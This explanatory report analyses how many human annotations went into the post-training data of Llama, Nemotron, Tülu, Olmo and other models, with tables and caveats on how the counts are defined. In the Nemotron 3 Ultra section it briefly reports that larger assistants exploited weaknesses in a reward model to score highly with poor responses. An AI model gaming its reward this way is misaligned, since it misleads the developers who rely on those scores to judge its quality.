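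The amount of human work in Llama 3's SFT data differed by skill, so the 2.4% figure doesn't apply to all of it. For tool use, Meta first trained the model on synthetic data, which left annotators fewer mistakes to fix, and then relied on human annotations and preferences. For mathematics, it asked people for questions on skills where the model was weak, and the model wrote the step-by-step solutions. For long documents, it used mostly synthetic data, because reading them is so tedious that human annotation was largely impractical.

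The final SFT mix also differs from the set of examples that Meta collected, because Meta repeated some high-quality sources several times and used only part of others. An SFT percentage can therefore rise without anyone writing new examples.

### The source of the "10 million" figure

The only large count of human annotations for Llama 3 comes from its model card, which predates the paper. Meta released the card with the first Llama 3 models on April 18, 2024, and promised a research paper in the coming months, as the AI newsletter Interconnects noted at the time in *Llama 3*. In the card, Meta describes the fine-tuning data as "publicly available instruction datasets, as well as over 10M human-annotated examples".

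*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), a paper from NVIDIA, cites this card for the statement that Llama 3 used 10 million samples for supervised fine-tuning and preference modeling. The card's sentence doesn't mention those two uses, although they are a reasonable interpretation of "fine-tuning data". The paraphrase also omits "over" and "human-annotated".

The missing words affect a comparison later in the same paper. Wang and colleagues write that their method needed only 1% as much data as Llama 3, counting about 10,000 preference pairs and 100,000 SFT samples. But models wrote most of the responses in those SFT samples, while Meta's 10 million examples are human-annotated. If we count only the pairs that people rated, the figure is closer to 0.1%, assuming that one of Meta's examples is equivalent to one pair.

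Meta's Llama 3 card doesn't define "example". The earlier Llama 2 card is the best available guide to the meaning because it has almost the same sentence.

| Model card | Release | Fine-tuning data besides public instruction datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | "over one million new human-annotated examples" |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | "over 10M human-annotated examples" |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | "over 25M synthetically generated examples" |

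The "over one million" examples on Llama 2's model card must include comparisons, because there were only 27,540 demonstrations. Demonstrations and comparisons together come to 1,445,631. Meta probably counted each comparison once, since counting the chosen and rejected responses separately would have given over 2.8 million, which would be strange to describe as "over one million".

If the Llama 3 card uses the same unit, Meta had about seven times as many human annotations for Llama 3 as for Llama 2, most of them comparisons. Meta could plausibly have collected that many in the nine months between the two releases. It would have needed about 8.6 million comparisons beyond the Llama 2 total, which would take 34 weeks at the rate of the last Llama 2 batch. Whether Meta kept collecting at that rate is unknown.

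But Meta may have changed the unit it counts. The Llama 3 paper defines an example in the preference data as a prompt with one response, either chosen or rejected. By that definition, each comparison produces two examples, or three if the annotator edited the chosen response, so 10 million examples would require at most about 5 million comparisons. At 3.8 turns per dialogue, those comparisons would come from around 1.3 million dialogues.

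The Llama 3 card also omits the word "new", so its 10 million may include the 1.4 million comparisons from Llama 2. It's unclear whether Meta counted the weak preferences that it later discarded, or model-written responses to human prompts. Even on the lower readings, this would be one of the largest human post-training datasets with a published count, but the apparent growth since Llama 2 would fall from about 7 times to about 3.5 times, or less if the old data is included.

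Multiplying the percentages in the Llama 3 paper by the model card's figure of 10 million would not give the paper's missing totals, because the card describes the April models and the paper describes the data for the July models. The percentages also cover only comparisons, while the card's figure may include demonstrations.

### The change in the Llama 3.1 card

Three months later, the card for the next release, Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B* (2024), listed "over 25M synthetically generated examples" instead of a human count. Meta still used human data. Its paper from the same day describes six rounds of human comparisons, and the card's safety section mentions "human-generated data from our vendors" without giving an amount.

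The two numbers can't show how the balance between human and synthetic data changed, because the April card has no synthetic count and the July card has no human count. The July figure is broadly consistent with the paper. If 14.89% of the 25 million examples were code, as in the SFT mix, there would be about 3.7 million synthetic code examples, compared with the "over 2.7M" that Meta reports.

The Llama 2 and Llama 3 model cards both state that neither the pretraining nor the fine-tuning data included Meta user data. The training-data section of the July Llama 3.1 card omits this statement.

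### What Meta disclosed for Llama 4

Meta's announcement of Llama 4 puts the overall training mixture at more than 30 trillion tokens but is less specific about the volume of post-training data. The announcement, as quoted in technical notes titled *llama 4*, describes a "lightweight" SFT stage, then reinforcement learning, then a "lightweight" DPO stage. Meta had found that too much SFT and DPO could over-constrain the model. During reinforcement learning, Meta continually used the model to filter out easy prompts.

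"Lightweight" suggests that Llama 4 needed fewer demonstrations and comparisons in those stages than Llama 3 did, but it could also mean shorter training on the same data. According to the news article *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, Meta removed the easiest 50% of training examples, as judged by other Llama models, and 95% of an unspecified dataset for Llama 4 Behemoth, a larger model in the same family. The original totals aren't available, so these percentages don't show how many examples remained or how many of them people had written.

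The *Meta Transparency Report* from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models lists public datasets, web crawling, licensing and usage data from Meta's products as sources of Llama 4's training data. The report's form has separate categories for data that people create or annotate and data that models generate, but Meta's list includes neither. The list is probably incomplete, since Llama 4 Maverick learned partly from the outputs of another model, Behemoth. The absence of human annotation is therefore weak evidence that Meta used none.

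## How many human annotations went into NVIDIA's Nemotron models?

NVIDIA released Nemotron-4 340B in June 2024. The *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for SFT and half for a reward model. Models generated over 98% of the data for SFT and preference training. Two months before the release, Meta had reported over 10 million human-annotated examples for Llama 3.

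The 10,000 SFT items are close in number to InstructGPT's 12,725 training demonstrations, but NVIDIA describes them only as human-annotated. People may have written the responses, or edited or approved text from a model. The 10,000 items for the reward model make up the HelpSteer2 dataset. Llama 2 had about 140 times that number of human comparisons.

The 20,000 figure may also leave out human work in datasets that NVIDIA reused. Its training mix included questions about financial reports and about tables, as well as parts of PRM800K, a set of human judgments on individual steps of mathematical solutions. NVIDIA lists these as additional sources and doesn't say whether the 20,000 includes any of them.

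### How many scores are in HelpSteer2

Annotators for HelpSteer2 rated each response from 0 to 4 on five attributes: helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They didn't choose between responses, although NVIDIA calls the dataset "10k human preference data". The released dataset has 10,681 prompts with two responses each, and at least three people rated each response.

| Unit | Calculation | Total |
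|---|---|---|
| Prompts, or pairs of responses | as released | 10,681 |
| Rated responses | 2 per prompt | 21,362 |
| Published scores | 5 per response | 106,810 |
| Individual human scores | at least 3 people per published score | at least 320,430 |

The "10k" therefore represents at least 320,000 human decisions, about 30 per item. These decisions are far from independent, because each annotator who read a response gave it all five scores, and an unhelpful response is often also incorrect.

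### How NVIDIA stretched the ratings

NVIDIA collected these ratings mainly to train a reward model, rather than the assistant itself. The reward model then scored many more responses than people had rated.

The reward model is the Nemotron-4 base model with its last layer replaced. The original layer turned the model's internal state h into a probability for each possible next token. The new layer turns h into five numbers, s = Wh, one for each attribute, and training moves these numbers toward the human scores. The overall reward is a weighted sum of the five. NVIDIA found that this worked better than training on pairs, because the model could learn to distinguish helpfulness from length.

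With the reward model in place, NVIDIA produced training data as follows:

1. A model wrote prompts from lists of topics and keywords. NVIDIA added real prompts that users had sent to chatbots.
2. A model played both user and assistant to produce three-turn conversations. The reward model scored them, and NVIDIA discarded those below a threshold.
3. For preference training, several models answered each prompt. The reward model scored the answers, and the scores decided which response to label as chosen and which as rejected.
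4. NVIDIA trained a new assistant on this data and used it to generate the next, better round of data.

Some preferences came from sources other than the reward model. For mathematics problems with known answers, and for instructions that a program could check, NVIDIA paired correct responses with incorrect ones. In early rounds it also had a general-purpose language model choose the better response in each pair twice, with the order swapped, and kept the pair only if both choices matched. NVIDIA later switched to the reward model, which was right on 87% of difficult test pairs, compared with 54% for the language model.

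The size of the difference between two scores was useful too. DPO, the method NVIDIA used first, learns only which response is better. NVIDIA followed it with a new method, reward-aware preference optimization (RPO), in which the assistant also learns by how much. For a chosen response y_c and a rejected response y_l, RPO pushes the quantity

β log[π(y_c | x) / π_ref(y_c | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]

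toward the gap between their rewards, r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_l). Here π is the assistant, π_ref is a fixed earlier version of it, and β controls how strongly training holds the two together. If the rejected response was nearly as good, the assistant has little reason to avoid it. Llama 2's annotators had to mark the strength of each preference by hand, whereas here the reward model estimated it.

NVIDIA used 160,000 preference examples for DPO and 300,000 for RPO, which is 16 and 30 times the number of items in HelpSteer2. Three rounds of RPO raised the assistant's score on a test of following precise instructions from 61.7% to 79.9%. Programs checked some of the responses used to train this skill, so the gain can't be attributed entirely to human ratings. NVIDIA attributes the reward model's accuracy partly to the strength of its base model, so the same 10,000 rated pairs might have produced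 a less accurate reward model from a weaker base.

### What the 98% measures

The sizes of the training stages show roughly where the percentage comes from.

| Stage | Examples |
|---|---|
| SFT on code | about 800,000 |
| General SFT | 200,000 |
| DPO | 160,000 |
| RPO | 300,000 |
| Total | about 1,460,000 |

The 20,000 human-annotated items are 1.4% of this total, which fits NVIDIA's figure of over 98% synthetic. Without the code stage, they would be 3% of the remaining 660,000 examples, and the synthetic share would be 97%. A developer can therefore raise its synthetic share by generating more code, even if the amount of human work stays the same.

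The 98% is a share of examples, so a generated Python exercise counts the same as a HelpSteer2 item. It would be a badly misleading measure of effort, since at least three people read and scored every HelpSteer2 response, while generating another exercise takes almost no human time.

It also doesn't measure how much of the information came from people. NVIDIA trained the reward model on HelpSteer2 and used it to rank responses in most of the preference data, so the human ratings influenced hundreds of thousands of examples that count as synthetic. NVIDIA doesn't report training the assistant without the human data, so it's unknown how much worse it would have been.

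Some of the synthetic examples probably contain human writing as well. NVIDIA took prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations with chatbots, and paired them with model responses. The users who wrote these prompts were not hired as annotators. NVIDIA found that the same model's responses scored lower on helpfulness for the users' prompts than for synthetic ones, and took this to mean that the users' prompts were harder and more complex.

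### From HelpSteer to HelpSteer3-Preference

HelpSteer2 is the second in a series of four public datasets. The counts of human decisions below are minimums because they leave out judgments that NVIDIA discarded.

| Dataset | Released | Items | Languages | Human decisions, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | November 2023 | 37,120 rated responses | English | 185,600 scores |
| HelpSteer2 | June 2024 | 21,362 rated responses | English | 320,430 scores |
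| HelpSteer2-Preference | October 2024 | 9,125 compared pairs | English | 27,375 choices |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | March 2025 | 40,476 compared pairs | English and 13 others | 121,428 choices |

The first HelpSteer has up to four responses per prompt, rated on the same five attributes as HelpSteer2. It has more responses than HelpSteer2 but fewer individual scores at these minimums, because several people rated each response in HelpSteer2.

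For HelpSteer2-Preference, NVIDIA asked annotators which response they preferred in pairs from HelpSteer2. Bansal and colleagues had found that preferences inferred from ratings often disagree with direct comparisons, so the answers gave NVIDIA information that the HelpSteer2 ratings did not. Adding the two datasets together would count about 9,000 response pairs twice, although the human judgments are separate. The new judgments came too late for Nemotron-4, which NVIDIA had released four months earlier.

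*HelpSteer3-Preference* has more than four times as many pairs as its predecessor. Its prompts came from users' conversations with chatbots, and 17 models, including Nemotron-4 340B, generated the responses.

| Subset | Pairs | Share | Requirement for annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 46.0% | none beyond the basic standard |
| Code | 8,857 | 21.9% | experience in software engineering |
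| Multilingual | 8,063 | 19.9% | fluency in the language |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 12.2% | a relevant degree |

The multilingual pairs are unevenly spread. Chinese makes up 30.2% of them, or about 2,430 pairs, while Indonesian makes up 2.1%, or about 170.

Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated HelpSteer3-Preference. NVIDIA kept three judgments per pair, or fewer than 19 per person, while InstructGPT had about 1,280 rankings for each of its 40 or so contractors. HelpSteer3-Preference therefore reflects the opinions of far more people, each with much less practice at the task.

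NVIDIA published fewer pairs than people judged, but more than it used to train reward models. It dropped a pair if even the three closest judgments were more than two points apart on a scale from −3 to 3. For the remaining pairs, it averaged those three judgments and rounded the result. If the result was zero, NVIDIA released the pair as a tie but didn't train reward models on it. Ties seem to be more common in the multilingual subset, where judgments cluster around zero. A different company managed the annotators for that subset, and they gave more hedged answers, although the prompts may also have been easier.

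### More pairs, fewer decisions

HelpSteer3-Preference has almost four times as many pairs as HelpSteer2 but only about 38% as many individual decisions, because three people gave ten scores each for a HelpSteer2 pair, while three people made one choice each for a HelpSteer3-Preference pair. The newer dataset did not necessarily take less work. If the same person scored both responses in a HelpSteer2 pair, annotators had to review a pair about 32,000 times for HelpSteer2 and at least 121,428 times for HelpSteer3-Preference.

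Each task probably took longer in HelpSteer3-Preference than in HelpSteer2-Preference, too. A conversation and its two candidate responses average about 3,700 characters in HelpSteer2-Preference and about 6,000 in HelpSteer3-Preference, where the average for code is about 7,500. Annotators could search the web to check facts but weren't allowed to use language models.

Annotators also had to justify every choice in 10 to 50 words of English. If they followed this rule, the 121,428 judgments that NVIDIA kept came with between 1.2 million and 6.1 million words of explanation. The dataset may therefore contain several times as much human writing as InstructGPT's demonstrations, which total about 470,000 words, but a count of pairs doesn't include this writing.

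### Human preferences in Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA released Nemotron 3 Nano, a much smaller model, in December 2025. For RLHF it trained a generative reward model, which reasons in writing about two responses before scoring them. The training data came from three sources:

- HelpSteer3-Preference;
- part of a public set of about 140,000 votes from LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models;
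- synthetic safety data.

NVIDIA gives no total for this mixture, but the first two sources contain about 180,000 human-judged pairs. The reward model was trained on fewer than that, because NVIDIA used only votes whose license allowed commercial use. At most 40,476 of the pairs came from annotators NVIDIA had commissioned. Members of the public voted on the rest, as they did for the Stack Exchange data in Meta's pool for Llama 2.

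No one judged the pairs in the safety data individually. For a harmful request, NVIDIA labeled a safe response as chosen and an unsafe one as rejected, and for a harmless request it labeled a helpful response as chosen and a needless refusal as rejected. A classifier helped sort the responses. NVIDIA also showed the reward model every pair in both orders so that it wouldn't learn to favor whichever response came first. This doubled the number of training examples but added no human judgments.

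Each step of RLHF used the reward model to compare responses to 128 prompts, with 16 responses per prompt. Comparing every response with every other would have taken 120 comparisons per prompt, so NVIDIA arranged the responses in a circle and compared each with the next, which took 16 comparisons per prompt, or 2,048 per step. After 20 steps, the reward model had made 40,960 comparisons, more than the number of human-annotated pairs in HelpSteer3-Preference.

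Nano's SFT stage used over 18 million samples, compared with about one million for Nemotron-4. Commissioned human preference data grew more slowly over the same period, rising about fourfold from 10,681 pairs to at most 40,476, so the human share of the data almost certainly fell.

### Nemotron 3 Ultra and 3.5 Super

The largest Nemotron 3 model came out in June 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that larger assistants had become better at exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, earning high scores for responses that weren't good. NVIDIA therefore built a larger reward model and trained it on more data. The paper's description of the reward model doesn't give the amount of data or say how much of the new data came from people.

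NVIDIA is much more exact about synthetic data than about human annotations. It counts 95,164 mathematics problems, 285,516 written solutions to them, and another 259,915 solutions that use tools. It describes the data that involved outside companies but doesn't count it. Vendors helped prepare research questions that take 50 to 100 web searches to answer, and the company AfterQuery supplied office assignments. In both cases, people contributed the tasks, and models then produced the worked examples that Ultra learned from. People also contribute tasks to much of the reinforcement learning in these recipes.

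Human preferences also affect Ultra less directly than they affected Nemotron-4. They influence a reward model, which NVIDIA used to train a separate "chat teacher" over several rounds. After each round, NVIDIA looked for weaknesses and collected data to address them. Ultra then learned to imitate this teacher, along with more than ten others that specialized in subjects such as programming and web search. There may be no single preference dataset to count, because NVIDIA kept adding to the data during training.

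Nemotron 3.5 Super followed in October 2026. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes a similar teacher, whose training mix includes "newly collected preference data". The passage gives no number, and the kind of data is unclear. "Collected" suggests that people made the judgments, but they could have been commissioned annotators or members of the public. NVIDIA may also have used some of this data only as a source of prompts for RLHF. NVIDIA is releasing post-training datasets with the model, but its summary of the release doesn't mention these preferences. Lightning, the smaller model in the same report, went through SFT and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards but had no RLHF stage of its own.

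NVIDIA searched the post-training data for questions that also appear in public tests and removed 20,671 samples, which it puts at around 0.09% of the data. This implies a total of roughly 23 million samples, or between 22 and 24 million allowing for rounding.

You can infer very little about the amount of human data from the synthetic share of a dataset that large. If models generated 98% of 23 million items, the other 2% could still be about 460,000 human-annotated items, more than 20 times as many as NVIDIA used for Nemotron-4.

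## How much of Tülu and other fully open recipes was made by people?

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, releases the post-training data for its Tülu and Olmo models along with the models, so readers can work out the human share of each source. This isn't possible for Llama 3 or Nemotron. People wrote between 12% and 24% of the responses in Tülu 3's SFT data, depending on what counts as human writing, and made none of the comparisons in its preference data.

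### Who wrote the Tülu 3 SFT data

Ai2 trained Tülu 3 from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) list 939,344 SFT examples from 19 sources. They generally kept an existing response if a person or a leading model had written it. If a prompt had no response, or only one from a weaker model, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote a new one. The table below combines three mathematics sources and two safety sources.

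| Source | Examples | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardcoded | 240 | Ai2 staff | Ai2 staff |
| OpenAssistant | 7,132 | volunteers | volunteers |
| No Robots | 9,500 | expert annotators | expert annotators |
| Aya | 100,000 | volunteers | volunteers |
| FLAN v2 | 89,982 | researchers, using older datasets | mostly people, for older datasets |
| SciRIFF | 10,000 | researchers, using older datasets | mostly people, for older datasets |
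| TableGPT | 5,000 | unclear | unclear |
| WildChat | 100,000 | chatbot users | GPT-4 |
| NuminaMath-TIR | 64,312 | mostly people | a model |
| OpenMathInstruct 2 | 50,000 | mostly models | a model |
| Persona mathematics | 219,940 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Persona Python | 34,999 | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Persona instruction following | 29,980 | GPT-4o | GPT-4o |
| Evol CodeAlpaca | 107,276 | models | models |
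| CoCoNot | 10,983 | mostly models | models |
| WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix | 100,000 | mostly models | models |

The first four rows contain 116,872 examples that people wrote to train assistants, or 12.4% of the mix. Aya, a multilingual collection, accounts for 100,000 of them, and the rest make up 1.8% of the mix. Aya's contributors could correct an existing example instead of writing a new one, so not all of its text is original human writing.

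FLAN is harder to classify because people produced most of its answers, but years earlier and for other purposes. FLAN added instructions to datasets that researchers had built for older language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. One written instruction can apply to thousands of examples, and the answer is often a word or a short phrase. Including FLAN raises the human share to 22.0%. Adding SciRIFF and TableGPT as well would raise it to 23.6%, leaving 717,490 responses written by models.

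People wrote a larger share of the prompts than of the responses. Roughly 40% of the examples contain some human writing if we also count WildChat, whose prompts come from unpaid users, and NuminaMath, whose problems come largely from exams and competitions.

Very little of this writing was new. The 240 hardcoded examples are 24 handwritten ones, each repeated ten times. Ai2 also wrote 33 sample instructions with checkable requirements, such as a fixed number of paragraphs, and GPT-4o generated 29,980 new instructions modeled on them. The rest of the human-written responses came from existing datasets.

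Ai2 retrained the smallest model several times, each time leaving out one part of the mix. Its average score fell from 60.1 to 58.9 without WildChat, 58.6 without the persona data, 58.2 without the mathematics data and 58.0 without the safety data. None of these tests removed the human-written sets as a group, so they don't show how much the human responses helped.

### A preference mix without human labels

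Tülu 3's preference data contains 354,192 pairs. Ai2 used 271,409 of them for its 8-billion-parameter model and 334,302 for the 70-billion-parameter one, so adding those two figures would count most pairs twice.

| Source of the prompts | Pairs | Who judged the responses |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the SFT mix | 116,355 | GPT-4o |
| WildChat | 110,782 | GPT-4o |
| Older instructions with added requirements | 65,530 | GPT-4o |
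| UltraFeedback | 41,635 | GPT-4o |
| Persona instruction following | 19,890 | no one |

For most prompts, Ai2 adapted UltraFeedback's method and had GPT-4o score responses from four models on four aspects. Ai2 used the response with the highest average score as the chosen response and picked the rejected one at random from the lower-scoring responses. If every pair in the first four rows came from a full set of scores, GPT-4o gave about 5.3 million scores.

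For the persona pairs, GPT-4o rewrote an instruction to drop one of its requirements, then answered the easier version. That answer broke the original instruction, so Ai2 could label it as rejected without needing a judge to compare it with another answer.

Ai2 therefore collected no new human preference labels for this mix and reused no existing ones. It took only the prompts from UltraFeedback. It rejected NVIDIA's human-rated HelpSteer2 because some of its prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations whose users hadn't agreed to let them be used for training.

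The choice of model judge made little difference. Ai2 had five models label the same 10,000 prompts and responses, and the assistants trained on the resulting labels had average scores between 56.6 and 57.3. The number of different prompts mattered more than the number of pairs. Ai2 expanded UltraFeedback from about 64,000 pairs to 383,000 by pairing more of the responses to each prompt, and the larger set performed about the same, so a sixfold increase in a published pair count may add almost nothing to training.

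### MultiPref and the value of human labels

Ai2 researchers collected human preferences for a separate dataset, MultiPref. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that it contains 10,461 pairs of responses to 5,323 prompts. From a pool of 227 annotators, two people with graduate degrees in the relevant field and two ordinary crowdworkers judged each pair, for a total of 41,844 overall judgments. Each annotator also compared the responses separately on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, which brings the total to 167,376 human decisions, or 16 per pair.

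Lambert and colleagues tested their synthetic pipeline on MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and UltraFeedback. They kept the prompts from these datasets, but had models write new responses and GPT-4o judge them. Assistants trained on the new versions did better than those trained on the originals.

The responses changed along with the labels, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-4o is a better judge than people. UltraFeedback's original labels already came from a model, so better responses could explain much of the improvement. A fair comparison would keep the same responses and change only the judge.

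MultiPref's four judgments per pair also show disagreement that a single label would hide. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of the pairs, not counting cases where everyone marked a tie or only a slight preference. Most of the disagreements the team sampled came from differences in taste or from ambiguous prompts. Length was a factor in 38% of the sampled MultiPref cases, and errors in the responses in only 14%.

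Zhang and colleagues trained one reward model on majority labels and another on every individual judgment, then tested both on 500 held-out pairs. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the first model gave the response it scored higher an average 66% chance of winning. The second gave 58%, which is closer to the 50% that a tie implies. But both models were still overconfident when annotators disagreed. Extra judgments on the same pair can therefore be useful, though standard training methods don't fully use them.

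### From Tülu 1 to Olmo 3

The first Tülu recipe used a far larger share of human data than later ones. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023) combined seven public datasets, four of them human-written, in *How Far Can Camels Go?* The table compares that mix with later ones. "Converted datasets" means FLAN and, for Tülu 1, another 100,000 examples that add human-written reasoning to existing questions.

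| Recipe | SFT examples | Written by people to train assistants | Same, plus converted datasets | Preference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 1 (2023) | 490,694 | 49,806 (10.2%) | 249,806 (50.9%) | none |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | 939,344 | 116,872 (12.4%) | 206,854 (22.0%) | 354,192 |
| Olmo 3 Instruct (2025) | 2,152,112 | up to 107,188 (5.0%) | up to 197,169 (9.2%) | 259,922 |
| Olmo 3 Think, 7B (2025) | 2,268,468 | at most 290 | at most 290 | 200,000 |

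From Tülu 1 to Olmo 3 Instruct, the SFT data grew more than fourfold, while the human-written part, including converted datasets, shrank by about a fifth. The human share fell mainly because Ai2 added much more model-written data. The third column rises for Tülu 3 only because of Aya, without which it would fall from 49,806 to 16,872 and then to 7,201.

Even in Tülu 1, people wrote a much smaller share of the text than of the examples. FLAN's answers averaged 31 tokens, while model responses in ShareGPT averaged 358. Multiplying these averages by the number of examples gives a human share of 10% to 20% of the response text, depending on whether the averages are per reply or per conversation.

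Wang and colleagues also tested the effect of adding model-written data. A 13-billion-parameter model averaged 39.2 when trained on the four human-written datasets alone and 45.2 when trained on all seven. About half of that gain came from one test in which GPT-4 judged the answers, and the team found that GPT-4 favored long, varied responses. Without that test, the average still rose from 40.1 to 42.9, mostly because of better programming scores. The larger mix had nearly twice as many examples, so the gain doesn't necessarily mean that models wrote better examples than people did.

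*Camels in a Changing Climate* reports that for Tülu 2, also released in 2023, Ai2 cut the SFT data by 100,000 samples, including some from FLAN. Ai2 did this to save computing power, at a time when other research suggested that a few good examples were enough. Tülu 2 also introduced preference training to the series. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that OLMo 2 followed Tülu 3's methods with a focus on permissively licensed data.

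### Human prompts with new responses

*Olmo 3* (2025) describes two kinds of assistant, Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The training data for both includes prompts from OpenAssistant and Aya, but DeepSeek R1 wrote new responses with reasoning for Think. The 7B Think mix contains 105,397 examples with prompts from those two datasets and none of their human-written responses. A dataset's name in a table of training data therefore doesn't show that the model was trained on the human answers in it.

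The only responses in the Think mix that people may have written are those to 290 prompts about the model's identity. The total of 2.27 million includes repeated prompts, because Ai2 sometimes kept as many as 16 model solutions to one problem.

The Instruct figures in the table are upper limits because Ai2 may not have kept all the human responses. It replaced answers from older GPT models with answers from GPT-4.1, but its description of that step doesn't mention human-written answers. No Robots is missing from the mix, probably because its license forbids commercial use and Ai2 filtered out data with that restriction.

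Some evidence from this project suggests the converted human data still helped. In a small-scale experiment on an earlier model, adding FLAN to a base mix of 100,000 examples raised the average score from 29.0 to 30.3, and adding Aya raised it to 29.1. The tests covered subjects such as mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and weren't designed to measure Aya's main benefit, which is practice in other languages.

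### Preference pairs that no one judged

Ai2 stopped using a judge for Think's preference data. It took each chosen response from Alibaba's Qwen3 32B and each rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about 50 times smaller, on the assumption that the larger model's response was better. All 200,000 pairs came from this method, known as delta learning. For Instruct's 259,922 pairs, Ai2 combined delta learning with judgments by a GPT model.

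These pairs were useful because of the contrast between their two responses. Ai2 found that training a development model to imitate the larger model's responses lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5, while training the same model to prefer those responses over the smaller model's raised the score to 72.9.

*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older UltraFeedback method needs four responses judged per prompt, while delta learning needs none. But the paper found that delta learning worked well only for training an assistant directly with DPO, not for training reward models. Delta learning also requires a large and a small model from the same family that are both competent in the subject.

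The most recent of these recipes, Olmo Hybrid, added no new human data to the Instruct mix, because it reuses Olmo 3's Instruct data for both SFT and preference training (*Olmo Hybrid*, 2026). Ai2 announced the model in March 2026 to test a different network design. Its Think version adds examples of using software tools, a kind of data that models had generated for Olmo 3.

### The same human data in many models

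The human writing in these recipes comes from a few public datasets. The counts below are Ai2's, and most were made after sampling or filtering, so the original releases can be larger.

| Dataset | Maker | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| FLAN v2 | Google | 100,000 in Tülu 1; 89,982 in Tülu 3 |
| Aya | Cohere's research lab and volunteers | 202,285 available; 100,000 in Tülu 3 |
| OpenAssistant | volunteers | 34,795 in Tülu 1; 7,132 in Tülu 3 |
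| Dolly | Databricks employees | 15,011 in Tülu 1 |
| No Robots | Hugging Face, with expert annotators | 9,500 in Tülu 3 |

OpenAssistant's count fell by almost 80% between Tülu 1 and Tülu 3, although its volunteers' work hadn't changed. Ai2 simply used less of it.

Some of these collections also contain others. *An Overview of Instruction Tuning Data* describes the 2022 version of FLAN as a combination of P3, Super-NaturalInstructions, an earlier version of FLAN and some additional data. OPT-IML Bench draws on the same three collections. Wang and colleagues left Super-NaturalInstructions, with its 96,913 examples, out of Tülu 1 because FLAN already included most of its tasks. UltraFeedback also contains FLAN prompts, so Tülu 3 could use FLAN prompts in SFT, reuse them for preference training, and get more of them through UltraFeedback.

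Reused data can also be counted as a different kind of annotation. MosaicML's dataset *mosaicml instruct v3* combines Dolly with data derived from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. It consists of instructions and responses, so work that Anthropic counted as preference judgments can appear in another developer's count of SFT examples.

Outside researchers also reuse Ai2's complete mixes. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how text about AI affects models' behavior, used Olmo 3's SFT data, including the same number of OpenAssistant examples (7,132). *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026), a study of creativity, based its training on the same mix of about 2.15 million examples.

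Tülu 3, Olmo 3 Instruct, Olmo Hybrid and *Alignment Pretraining* each use 7,132 OpenAssistant examples, so adding their counts gives 28,528, four times the number that volunteers wrote for this subset. Double counting the larger sets causes a bigger error. Tülu 3 and Olmo 3 Instruct together list about 404,000 human-written examples if FLAN is included, but their OpenAssistant, Aya and FLAN counts are almost identical. If those are the same examples, the two recipes contain only about 207,000 different ones.

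## Which other developers publish counts, and do any rules require them?

Most other developers publish either a total that mixes human and synthetic data or no total. Only two of the reports below come close to giving a plain count of human work, and one is about a reward model, not an assistant. California and the European Union now make developers describe their training data, but neither requires a count of human annotations.

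### Two human counts

*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) gives the clearer of the two counts, with 150,000 manually labeled examples used for its reward model. Each example ranks three responses, so the set contains 450,000 pairs. InstructGPT had about a third as many rankings, but they were longer. At five responses each, they would contain about 511,000 pairs before ties were dropped.

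The other count is much smaller and harder to interpret. In *Yi* (2024), the Chinese company 01.AI describes an SFT set of "less than 10K" conversations, which it calls "manually annotated". That phrase could mean that people wrote the conversations, but the rest of the description supports a weaker reading:

- The prompts came at least partly from open-source collections.
- 01.AI made the instructions more complex in stages, drawing on WizardLM, a method in which a language model does the rewriting. It's unclear whether people or a model did this for Yi.
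- 01.AI polished every conversation over several rounds and rewrote repetitive replies.

The description leaves out who wrote the first draft of each response. The safest reading is that people examined and edited just under 10,000 conversations. The number of human-written demonstrations could be close to zero, or it could exceed 10,000 because each conversation has several turns. The count may also exclude 01.AI's safety data, which the company built separately and mixed in without giving its size.

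01.AI chose a small set because it gave better results in early experiments than open-source sets with several hundred thousand entries. Meta had drawn the same conclusion when it stopped at 27,540 demonstrations for Llama 2. 01.AI doesn't publish the scores from its experiments, so it's hard to tell how much of the advantage came from human editing and how much from better prompts.

### Totals with no human share

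Five developers give totals without stating what share is human. These totals appear in three reports from China, *Baichuan 2* (2023), the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). They also appear in Alibaba's *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) and *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024), and in *Command A* (2025) from the Canadian company Cohere.

| Model | Count | What one item is | What people did |
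|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan 2 | over 100,000 | SFT example | labeled prompts |
| InternLM2 | 10 million | SFT example | unclear |
| InternLM2 | up to 2.4 million | preference pair | judged some of them |
| Qwen2 | more than 500,000 | SFT example | unclear |
| Qwen2.5 | over 1 million | SFT example | unclear |
| Qwen2.5 | about 150,000 | preference pair | reviewed some of them |
| Command A | about 350,000 | "high quality" reward-model sample | judged some of them |
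| Command A | about 4 million | "lower quality" reward-model sample | judged some of them |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 804,745 | SFT example | checked some of them |
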